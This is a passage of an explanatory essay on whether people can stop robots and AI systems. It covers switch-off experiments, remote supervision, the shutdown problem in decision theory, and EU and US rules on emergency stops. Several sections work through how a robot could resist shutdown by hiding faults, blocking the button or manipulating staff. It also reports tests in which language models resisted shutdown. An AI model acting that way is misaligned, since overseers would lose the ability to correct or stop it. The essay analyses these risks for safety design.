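In the earlier study, *"Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!"* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with a talking desktop robot. The experimenters then told them to switch the robot off with a dial, having warned them that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. The robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as the dial turned. The researchers could analyse data from 38 of the 49 participants, and all 38 switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average if the robot had been polite and good at the game, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. These averages are rough because each group had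 only 8 to 11 people.

The second experiment gave people more freedom to refuse. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann and colleagues (2018) studied 85 people, nearly all students, who spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A voice from a loudspeaker then told them they could switch it off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot said it was scared and asked them not to. Thirteen of these left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot did not object.

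Six people said they did not want to act against the robot's will, according to ZME Science. Others felt sorry for it, wanted to see whether it would keep talking to them, or worried about doing something wrong, and one said simply that she had the choice.

That last answer may explain much of the difference between the two results. In the first experiment, people were told to switch the robot off, and leaving it on would have meant disobeying. In the second, they received an offer, which they rated on average about halfway between a request and a free choice, so some of the 13 may not have thought they were refusing anything.

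People who did switch Nao off also hesitated longer if it objected. Without an objection, they took 4 to 5 seconds. The longest average delay, 14.4 seconds, was in the group whose robot had been businesslike and impersonal before it objected. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the robot's earlier manner. But the times in that group varied enormously, so a few very slow people may account for much of the delay.

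Neither robot was endangering anyone, so the experiments don't show that a nurse would hesitate to switch off a robot that was crushing someone's hand. They are more relevant to a companion robot whose owner wants to switch it off for privacy. A manufacturer can avoid most of the problem by not programming its robots to plead, although a robot that composes its own sentences might plead anyway.

In the same experiment, 35 of the 71 people who tried to switch the robot off failed at the first attempt, and 11 people needed the experimenter's help, even though the experimenter had shown every participant the off-button and explained that they had to hold it down. This result is less famous but more worrying for safety. The participants were healthy students in a quiet room with nothing at stake. A frightened care-home resident would probably do worse, which is a good argument for a red button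 that works with a single press.

### Following a robot that has already erred

People may also fail to override a robot because they trust it too much. Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) tested this with a robot that guided 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room. For half of them, it first went into the wrong room and wandered about. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot directed people to an unfamiliar exit instead of the way they had come in. All 26 followed it, including those who had just seen it get lost.

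In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the door they knew.

The participants may have assumed that a university would not let them come to harm, which would make following the robot more reasonable than it looks. Each of them was also alone, whereas people in a real fire might watch what others do. But the robot's single bad performance a few minutes earlier seems to have made no difference, which is bad news for anyone who expects people to learn from a robot's mistakes and supervise it more closely afterwards.

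### One supervisor, twenty robots

Companies save little money if every robot needs its own supervisor, so they want one person to look after many. Suppose each of 20 robots needs attention 5 per cent of the time, and they need it independently of one another. The chance that none of them needs attention at a given moment is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 per cent

The chance that exactly one does is

20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 38 per cent

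For the remaining 26 per cent of the time, two or more need attention at once, and a single supervisor can help only one of them.

The real situation is worse, because this calculation assumes somebody else helps the second robot immediately. If that robot has to wait for the same supervisor, it still needs attention when the next robot gets into trouble, and a queue builds up. The last column of the table accounts for this queue, assuming that problems arise at random and that some take much longer to solve than others.

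| Robots per supervisor | Two or more need attention, with enough helpers | Two or more need attention, with one supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% of the time | 5% of the time |
| 10 | 9% | 21% |
| 20 | 26% | 73% |

With 20 robots and one supervisor, an average of three or four robots are stuck at any moment. Halving the number of robots reduces the overlap between stuck robots by much more than half. These figures don't cover events that affect every robot at once, such as the San Francisco power cut that left Waymo's cars waiting for responses.

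Robotaxi companies work with similar numbers. In November 2023, Cruise's chief executive said that its cars received remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time and that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for around 3,000 cars. That many assistants can keep up only if the average car needs help less than 2.3 per cent of the time.

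Waymo's remote assistants mostly answer questions sent by the cars, so they don't have to watch a screen continuously and the half-hour limit on attention doesn't apply. But the car's software has to detect that it needs help. In Tempe, the software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, far too late to ask anyone. Remote assistance therefore works much better for a stationary car whose software can't determine what to do than for a moving car whose software has misjudged the situation.

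A remote assistant can also give a wrong answer. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, sent a remote assistant a query about whether a school bus ahead had its stop signals on. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the signals were on, but the assistant answered no and the car drove past. The assistant had to judge the scene through the car's cameras and had not followed the drive until then.

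### Who gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that a person with nominal control over an automated system is often blamed for its failures. She calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers, because the nearest human operator takes the blame.

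The Tempe crash fits this description quite well. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Yet Uber had disabled the Volvo's emergency braking, programmed the one-second delay and removed the second operator.

The operator was partly to blame, though, because she knowingly broke a rule. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Elish's argument is stronger for an operator who tries to pay attention and fails, as many people would after an hour of watching a car drive itself correctly. A court that treated both operators alike would punish the second for a normal human limitation.

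The legal scholar Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms that public bodies use, and found that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. He argues that these policies make matters worse by lending legitimacy to flawed systems. An agency can answer any complaint about a bad algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision.

Green was writing about software that helps officials make decisions, but robot makers can use the same excuse. A company could put an unfinished humanoid in a care home, arguing that a night nurse is there to stop it, even though the nurse has 30 residents to look after. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both. A manufacturer would similarly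 have to show that night nurses actually stop the humanoid in time.

People are still useful as a safeguard. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that safety experts tend to treat variation in how people behave as a liability to eliminate or control, although few of their own solutions would work without it. A nurse may notice that a resident is frightened, or wedge open a door where the robot keeps getting stuck, even if no designer foresaw either problem. People are much better at this kind of adjustment than at waiting for a rare fault and reacting within two seconds.

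### What helps

There is good evidence that alerts help people take over sooner, although estimates of the benefit vary. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, covering 51 studies, found that alerts cut take-over time by 64.7 per cent, a much larger effect than the 0.58 seconds Zhang and colleagues found. Displays that project information into the driver's line of sight cut it by 14.8 per cent. Alerts help only with faults that the machine detects, and too many of them confuse people. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a system that compensates for a growing fault can hide the fault until nobody can control it.

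**Monitoring the supervisor.** After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and send a report to a manager. It also restored the second operator and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problem. Evidence from ordinary drivers is mixed. In a study published in 2024, IIHS followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They learned to respond to attention reminders before the warnings escalated, but the longer they used the system, the sooner they looked away again. A camera that tracks gaze would not have flagged the drivers in Victor's experiment, because they were looking straight at the obstacle.

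**Practice.** Drivers took over one second faster on their second attempt, a large gain from a single rehearsal. It is unclear whether this lasts, because both attempts were usually part of the same experiment. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them time in a simulator. Making the real machine fail more often would keep people alert, but they would stop trusting it. She also noted that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

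**Assigning fewer robots to each person** seems very effective, based on the staffing table, but it is also the most expensive remedy. Making the robots need help less often costs less. If each of the 20 robots needs attention 1 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent, two or more need it at once less than 2 per cent of the time. But the supervisor then has very little to do, so staying attentive becomes a problem again.

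Uber's most useful change was probably to let the car brake for itself in an emergency. Its software no longer holds back the brakes, and Volvo's own emergency braking stays on during automated driving. Uber also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. During an average take-over, a car travels about 30 metres at the new limit, compared with 55 metres at the old one, so even a slow operator has a better chance of stopping it in time.

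## Would a robot run by a learning system let itself be switched off?

A nurse who notices the danger in time may still fail to switch off a humanoid robot if its software has found a way to keep her from pressing the button. For this to happen, the robot needs a goal, enough ability to plan, and some means of affecting the switch, but it doesn't need a survival instinct. Researchers disagree about how likely that combination is and whether better design can prevent it.

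### Why staying on helps with almost any goal

The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot built to fetch coffee fails if somebody switches it off before it delivers the coffee. If its software ranks plans by how likely they are to succeed, it can rank a plan that includes blocking the switch above the same plan without that step. The same reasoning applies to a robot that folds laundry or patrols a corridor. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because different goals lead to the same intermediate step.

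The argument that a robot would resist being switched off needs at least four assumptions. The software must choose actions by predicting their results, which a simple robot vacuum cleaner does not do. Its model of the world must include the switch and some way to affect it. Being off must score worse than staying on, and no other goal in the software can outweigh the gain from staying on.

The second assumption excludes most of today's robots. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) write in *Corrigibility* that making a simple system shut down at the press of a button is straightforward. They expect trouble only from a system capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button or manipulating the people who might press it.

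The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the fourth assumption in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). He points out that a system may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, so a step that helps with one goal may conflict with the others. He is mainly concerned with arguments about human extinction, which depend on the stronger claim that a system would resist shutdown even when carrying on would cause a catastrophe. A care home has reason to worry about resistance that would cause much less harm.

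Mathematical versions of the argument have a similar gap, because they describe the range of possible goals and engineers do not pick goals at random. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) assumed that training fixes a system's goals only in the situations it has met, and that every goal compatible with the training is equally likely. For each goal that favours shutting down in a new situation, there is then an equally likely goal that favours any given way of staying on, so shutdown becomes unlikely if there are many such ways. Thorstad replies that learning systems carry lessons over to new cases, so one that would not steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to an earlier theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, because what happens under most rearrangements of a system's values reveals little about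 how that system will behave.

### The off-switch game

One proposed remedy is to leave the robot unsure what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this as a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to the person. Its goal is to get the person the highest value, but it has only a probability distribution over *U*. It has three choices:

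- It can act at once, bypassing the switch, which is worth E[*U*], the average of *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait, so that the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

If the person judges correctly, she allows the action when *U* is positive and presses the switch when *U* is negative. Waiting therefore produces *U* or 0, whichever is larger, and is worth E[max(*U*, 0)] on average. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* and never less than 0, its average cannot be less than either alternative:

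E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Waiting is strictly better if the robot considers both good and bad outcomes possible. The robot then has a reason to keep its switch working, because it can learn about *U* from the person's decision without giving anything up.

Suppose the humanoid finds a resident sitting on the edge of her bed and could lift her to her feet. It estimates a 0.6 probability that lifting her would help, worth +10, and a 0.4 probability that she would fall, worth −10.

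Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Switching itself off is worth 0, so the robot should wait for the nurse. Now suppose the nurse makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever case it is. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. The robot would choose wrongly 40 per cent of the time if it acted alone, so deferring is better only if the nurse errs less often than that.

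The kind of error also matters. If the nurse's only error is sometimes allowing a bad lift, waiting is worth 6 − 4*e*, which never falls below 2. An inattentive nurse therefore gives the robot no reason to bypass the switch, although she gives the resident little protection. If her only error is sometimes stopping a good lift, waiting is worth 6 − 6*e*, and bypassing her is worth more once *e* exceeds two-thirds. In this model, the incentive to disable the switch comes entirely from people pressing it when they shouldn't.

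#### A robot that becomes certain

The robot has less reason to defer as it learns. After thousands of lifts, it may estimate a 0.99 chance that a lift will help. Acting is then worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10*e*, so the robot should defer only if the nurse errs less than 1 per cent of the time. A robot that is certain a lift will help should defer only to someone who never errs.

A robot is sometimes right not to let itself be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child an off-switch. Resisting is dangerous when the robot is certain it is right but is mistaken.

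Keeping the robot permanently unsure does not solve this. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain defers readily but is too inefficient to be useful. A humanoid that asked permission for every step would keep a nurse with 30 residents busy all night. The game also assumes that asking has no downside. In the example, a penalty of more than 4 per request would outweigh the benefit of waiting, even with a nurse who never made mistakes.

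The person's decision is also the robot's only source of information in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

#### A robot with the wrong goal

The most serious objection is that the robot may be wrong about what it is trying to find out. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a robot has a 10 per cent chance of a programming error. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half, and the person knows which case it is. The error flips a sign, so the faulty robot values the −50 outcome at +54.

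The faulty robot then rates the risky action above the safe one in both cases. It learns from an order to shut down only which case it is in, so nothing the person says can change its choice. This happens in 5 per cent of games and causes an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the robot can gain in all the other games.

Soares and colleagues gave another example, a system told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would have reason to study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and to resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, however unsure it was about the drugs.

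In Carey's game, a fixed rule requiring the robot to obey shutdown orders made the average result positive again, at 0.9. The person could order the safe action and stop the robot if it disobeyed. But the losses returned when the robot had a route around the place where the rule applied.

A designer could try to make the robot uncertain about its own programming as well. But Carey thinks this would take far too much computation, because the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter. An off-switch is mainly needed when designers have made a mistake, so a guarantee that holds only if they have made none is of limited use.

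#### A robot that knows more than the person

Even a robot with the right goal may have reason to bypass a person who judges perfectly, if it can see something she cannot. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with an assistant that deletes files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

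| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing which code it has. With version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. With version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she agrees. The overall average is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the person's best responses stay the same, but the average rises to 1.75.

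A humanoid could be in the same position if its touch sensors detected a resident slipping while the nurse at the door saw nothing wrong. Letting it act would be better for everyone, provided its sensors and goal were both right.

Giving the person more information does not reliably fix this. If she knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can do no better than to always wait. But in a variant of the game, the assistant waited less often when the person knew more about her own computer, because the two could then divide the decisions more effectively. Garber and colleagues found that letting the assistant send a few more messages can also make it wait less, although always waiting is optimal again if it can report everything it has observed.

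Designers may reasonably accept a lower average result to get a robot that always waits, because the higher average depends on the robot having the right goal. In Carey's game, even a 10 per cent chance of a wrong goal made the arrangement a loss overall.

### Learning from interruptions

A robot can also learn to avoid its operators without planning to. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying them in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. These interruptions lower the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, though nobody intended to teach it that. A robot could learn to disable its stop button in the same way.

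The proposed solution has two parts. First, engineers treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's choice of action, rather than as an event in the world, like rain. Second, the learning method has to ignore the override, as some methods already do.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. Both estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward *r* just received and the value of the new situation *s*′, which a factor *γ* discounts because it lies in the future:

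Q-learning: *r* + *γ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), using the best available next action

Sarsa: *r* + *γ* × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), using the next action that the robot actually takes

Suppose the warehouse robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0. Half the time, the operator overrides the robot and makes it stand still. This example ignores discounting. Q-learning still values going outside at 1, because it uses the best next action whatever the operator does. Sarsa averages the 1 and the 0 to get 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting, so a robot using Sarsa stays indoors.

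A small change corrects Sarsa. When the operator overrides the robot, the software updates its estimate with an action the robot would have chosen itself. Orseau and Armstrong proved that the modified version, like Q-learning, eventually learns to behave as if nobody will interrupt it again.

The proof holds only if the robot sometimes ignores the button early in training and obeys it more and more reliably as training goes on. If the button always worked, the robot might never explore some situations enough to learn from them. Ignoring the button is acceptable in a simulation, but on a real robot among people it would break the rule that an emergency stop overrides everything else.

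The result also doesn't cover every learning method. Engineers often use policy-gradient methods to teach robots to walk. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a paper describing simple test environments, notes that these methods are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple modification sometimes makes them so.

Ignoring interruptions can also be a drawback. If the care home switches its humanoid off at 2 a.m. every day, the robot should put down its tray and move out of the doorway beforehand. A robot that behaves as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to prepare. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

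### Neither resisting nor seeking shutdown

Ignoring past interruptions is not enough for a robot that can predict future ones. Soares and colleagues set five requirements for such a system. It should:

- shut down when somebody presses the button
- not try to prevent anyone from pressing it
- not press the button itself or cause others to
- create other systems only if they also obey shutdown commands
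- otherwise do its normal job as well as possible

Designers could reward the robot for shutting down on command, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose the humanoid's software assigns a value of 10 to a night's work and *c* to an obedient shutdown. The nurse will press the button with probability 0.5. The robot could cut this probability to 0.1 by hiding a fault, but that would lower the value of the night's work to 9.

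Not hiding the fault: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × *c*

Hiding the fault: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × *c*

Hiding the fault scores higher if *c* is below 7.75. Suppose the robot could instead knock over trays, which would raise the probability of being switched off to 0.9 and again reduce the value of the night's work to 9. That scores higher if *c* is above 10.25. The robot therefore learns to conceal problems if the reward is too small and to alarm the staff if it is too large.

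In between, the robot does neither. But the safe range narrows as manipulation becomes easier, and when manipulation takes no effort, only *c* = 10 is safe. The value of the work also changes from night to night, so no fixed reward will work every night.

The best-known repair, called utility indifference, adjusts the reward so that shutting down always gives the robot exactly what it expected to get by carrying on. The robot then gains nothing by affecting the button, but it also gains nothing by protecting it. Carey showed that a trivial advantage, such as another use for the button's parts, can be enough to make the robot disable the button.

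Soares and colleagues argue that penalties for tampering are no better, because a capable system would search for forms of tampering that the penalties do not cover. They compare such penalties to a refrigerating element added to fix a toaster that burns bread.

#### Thornley's theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley showed in 2024 that the difficulty is quite general. His proof covers agents that have consistent preferences, are indifferent to whether they have tampered with the button, and respond only to what happens afterwards. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. It leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two.

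Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a robot might generally prefer to keep working but prefer to stop once a person asks it to, either because the request is evidence of danger or because the robot gives weight to people's wishes. Like the reasoning in the off-switch game, this works if the robot has roughly the right goal but fails in cases like Carey's.

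Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference between a longer and a shorter period of operation, and that choose well only among options of equal length. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained software agents this way to collect coins in small grid worlds, with nearly perfect results on their own measures. Thorstad argues that this indifference is a serious drawback, because an agent that can make the game longer by pressing a button will press it at random, even when a longer game would let it collect far more coins. A humanoid with the same indifference might let its battery run flat as often as it recharged it.

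Other proposals give up one of the assumptions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward total can satisfy all five requirements in every situation of a broad class, and ranks several objectives instead. The robot would consider its task only after meeting the higher-ranked safety objectives, so folding more laundry could never outweigh obeying a command to stop. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) drops the third requirement and makes shutdown the goal, arguing that such systems need not manipulate people into stopping them. Hurting somebody is an effective way for a robot to get switched off, so that argument has to be very reliable.

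### Tests of language models

Some robots now take their instructions from large language models, the software behind chatbots, and researchers have tested whether these models resist being shut down. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, tested 13 models and found that some resisted in up to 97 per cent of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports resistance in 3 of 10 runs with a real robot dog and in 52 of 100 simulated runs. In simulation, explicit instructions reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it.

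The models may have resisted shutdown because it was unclear whether finishing their task or allowing shutdown took priority, rather than because of a drive to keep running. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined this explanation in 2025. According to Thorstad, they found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions either explained how to comply or gave a reason for the shutdown. The abstract by Schlatter and colleagues partly supports this explanation, since resistance varied with the strength and clarity of the instruction. Resistance also varied with where the instruction appeared, and the models obeyed less when it was in the system prompt, the part of the input that developers normally use for standing rules.

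Ambiguous instructions seem to explain the results better than a general drive for self-preservation, at least for most of the models. No lives depended on the outcome, and the models named in the abstract date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. But a robot should stop even when the instruction is ambiguous, because a worker who sees an arm swinging towards a colleague will not explain her reasons or put the request in the right place. If a language model's obedience depends on careful wording, something other than the model should carry out the stop.

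### A stop outside the software's reach

Carey wanted a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could verify and that would work even if the rest of the system were full of errors. Factory robots already have a separate stop circuit that is close to this, so people can stop them without solving the shutdown problem.

The circuit works only if somebody presses the button. Software that cannot alter the circuit may still prevent this by hiding a fault or keeping the robot between the person and the button. Carey therefore also required that the system have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it, which a circuit cannot ensure. Engineers can reduce the problem by putting stop buttons in several places and giving staff a wireless one, so that the robot cannot block them all.

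Cutting the motors also may not stop the program. If a humanoid's planning software runs on a remote server, it can keep running after the body goes limp, and it may control other robots. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes a system's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which must include any other agents the system has created. The care home would need a second stop, on the server, that the software cannot reach either.

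For a walking humanoid, even the first stop is hard to keep separate, because the robot needs its balancing software to stay standing when it stops, as in the Siemens test cell. An independent power cut could be a backup if that software doesn't respond to the command, but the robot would fall.

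## What do laws require of off-switches and human override?

Many laws and official rules require that someone be able to stop a robot or an AI system, but few specify how fast it must stop or what state it must end up in. The EU has the most detailed requirements. An amendment of July 2026 split them between two laws, so the AI Act covers surgical robots and machinery law covers factory arms.

### The AI Act's stop button

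The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interrupt the system through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system.

Article 14 improves on the European Parliament's 2017 kill-switch clause by mentioning a safe state, so a surgical robot that went limp while holding a blood vessel would not comply. But the article does not define a safe state or set a time limit, and overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

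The details are left to harmonised standards. A company that follows these technical standards is presumed to comply with the law. The standards are late, and the European Union gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is a modest duty, and a paragraph about automation bias in the manual would probably not have helped the drivers in Victor's experiment, who crashed while looking straight at the obstacle.

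Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. There is no such rule for a machine that could injure someone, even though a second operator in Uber's test car might have noticed that the first was not watching the road.

The provider can build oversight into the system, specify measures for the buyer to carry out, or do both. A hospital might therefore receive a robot with an instruction to have a trained person watch it. Ben Green criticised this kind of untested oversight.

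### How the 2026 amendment divides machinery

Article 14 also covered high-risk AI in machinery until machinery moved to Section B of the Act's product list. The Commission must now add matching requirements to machinery law through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts itself unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object. These rules must apply by 2 August 2028.

EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, writes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that after the change, manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the whole machine. The stated aim is to reorganise the duties without eliminating them, but the level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

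Article 26 of the AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Commission does not have to reflect Article 26 in machinery law, probably because that law is mainly about manufacturers, so this duty could be lost. A care home would still have general duties to its staff and residents, but it might have no specific duty to ensure that its night nurse can supervise the humanoid.

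A humanoid for the home could be exempt from both stop requirements. Machinery law excludes household appliances for domestic use if they come under EU laws on electrical or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner fits that description, and 1X could argue that NEO does too, since it folds laundry. Article 14 would then apply only if NEO counted as high-risk for some other reason. General product law would still require NEO to be safe, but it does not specifically require an emergency stop.

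### Emergency stops in the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires emergency stops, as did the 2006 directive it replaces. The stop must work in every operating mode and halt the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". A manufacturer can leave out the stop if it would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time.

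The emergency stop must also, where necessary, trigger or permit "certain safeguard movements". This is useful for a robot that needs power to stay balanced, because it could let a humanoid kneel or step away from a resident before its power goes off.

Other clauses fit humanoids badly. Machinery must be stable enough not to fall over, and if its shape makes it unstable, the manufacturer must provide a way to anchor it, but an anchored humanoid can't walk around. A power failure must not cause any moving part to fall, but a humanoid that loses power falls over. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy to its motors. An "operational stop" can leave the power on, provided the machine monitors and maintains the stop. A humanoid could probably use this to stand still.

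These clauses do not ban humanoids, because a manufacturer need only come as close as possible to a requirement that the state of the art does not allow its machine to meet fully. Somebody still has to decide how close is enough, and the standards that should help are unfinished. ISO 25785-1 is still a draft. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a guide for manufacturers examined five planned ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots, and none had been published when it was written. In January 2027, a manufacturer may therefore know that its humanoid needs a safe stop but have no agreed description of one.

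The emergency stop rule also does not apply to a mobile machine's "travelling function", which separate braking rules cover. Remote-controlled machines, for example, must stop automatically and immediately if they receive a stop signal, detect a fault in a safety-related part or lose the signal that confirms the link. The drafters were probably thinking of vehicles, which have brakes for driving and can have a separate emergency stop for a digging arm or a saw. A humanoid uses the same legs to travel and to stay upright, so it is unclear which rule governs a stop in mid-stride, when an immediate halt could be the most dangerous response.

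#### Machines that learn

The regulation has extra requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which change how they act as they learn. They must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Software that makes safety decisions must record data about those decisions, and the manufacturer must make it possible to keep the data for a year.

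Two clauses come close to addressing the shutdown problem. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command, and manufacturers must prevent any changes during learning that could lead to a hazard. A robot that learned to ignore its stop button would clearly break these rules. It is less clear whether a robot would break them if it learned to hide a fault so that nobody pressed the button, because it would not have disobeyed a stop command.

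#### Supervisors and fleets

Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless forklifts, must have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a person elsewhere. The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, and only while able to see the area where it moves and works, directly or through cameras. If the function is not active, the machine must not operate.

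The regulation does not require the supervisor to watch all the time, and it directs designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which is in line with Bainbridge's views. But the regulation does not limit how many machines one person may supervise.

Its better safeguard against late intervention is that the machine must perform its safety functions without relying on the supervisor, and must either work in an enclosed zone or detect people and obstacles nearby. The care-home humanoid cannot work behind a fence, so safety would depend mostly on detection.

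Remote controls may affect only "the machinery or related product in question", and machines must respond only to the control units intended for them. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. These rules make it harder for a thief with a transmitter to stop someone else's robots. They are less clear on whether a manufacturer could send one stop command to a thousand humanoids after a faulty update. A shared stop is compulsory only for machines designed to work together, and only if it would be dangerous for the others to keep running when one stops. The regulation has no rule on who may order a fleet-wide stop or how many people must approve it.

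### Deactivating weapons

The Machinery Regulation excludes military machines, and the AI Act exempts military AI. In the United States, the main rules on stopping autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09*, which took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive is internal policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress.

Under the directive, the Department of Defense requires clear procedures for trained operators to "activate and deactivate system functions". DefenseScoop (2023) quotes a rule that weapons must end an engagement, or get more input from the operator before continuing, if they cannot stay within the time, area and other limits their commander intended. Ending the engagement is a sensible safe state, because a drone that stops an attack can still fly home, while one that loses power falls with its explosives on board. But the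 rule does not help if the weapon picks the wrong target within its limits.

The use of AI in these weapons must also follow the department's 2020 ethical principles. One of them calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behaviour, but it does not set a time limit or require anyone to watch each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 version, points out that the directive required a rigorous review by senior officials before development, with exemptions for some systems, but did not require a "human in the loop".

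The reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to make the reviews transparent and to limit waivers, which exempt a weapon from review. It also noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

An outside audit offers some evidence of how closely the department follows its other AI guidelines. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, although a 2021 memo encourages this. Monitoring matters because an operator can deactivate a misbehaving system in time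 only if someone notices what it is doing. However, the sample is small, the memo is not binding and some projects were at an early stage.

### Clearing driverless cars out of the way

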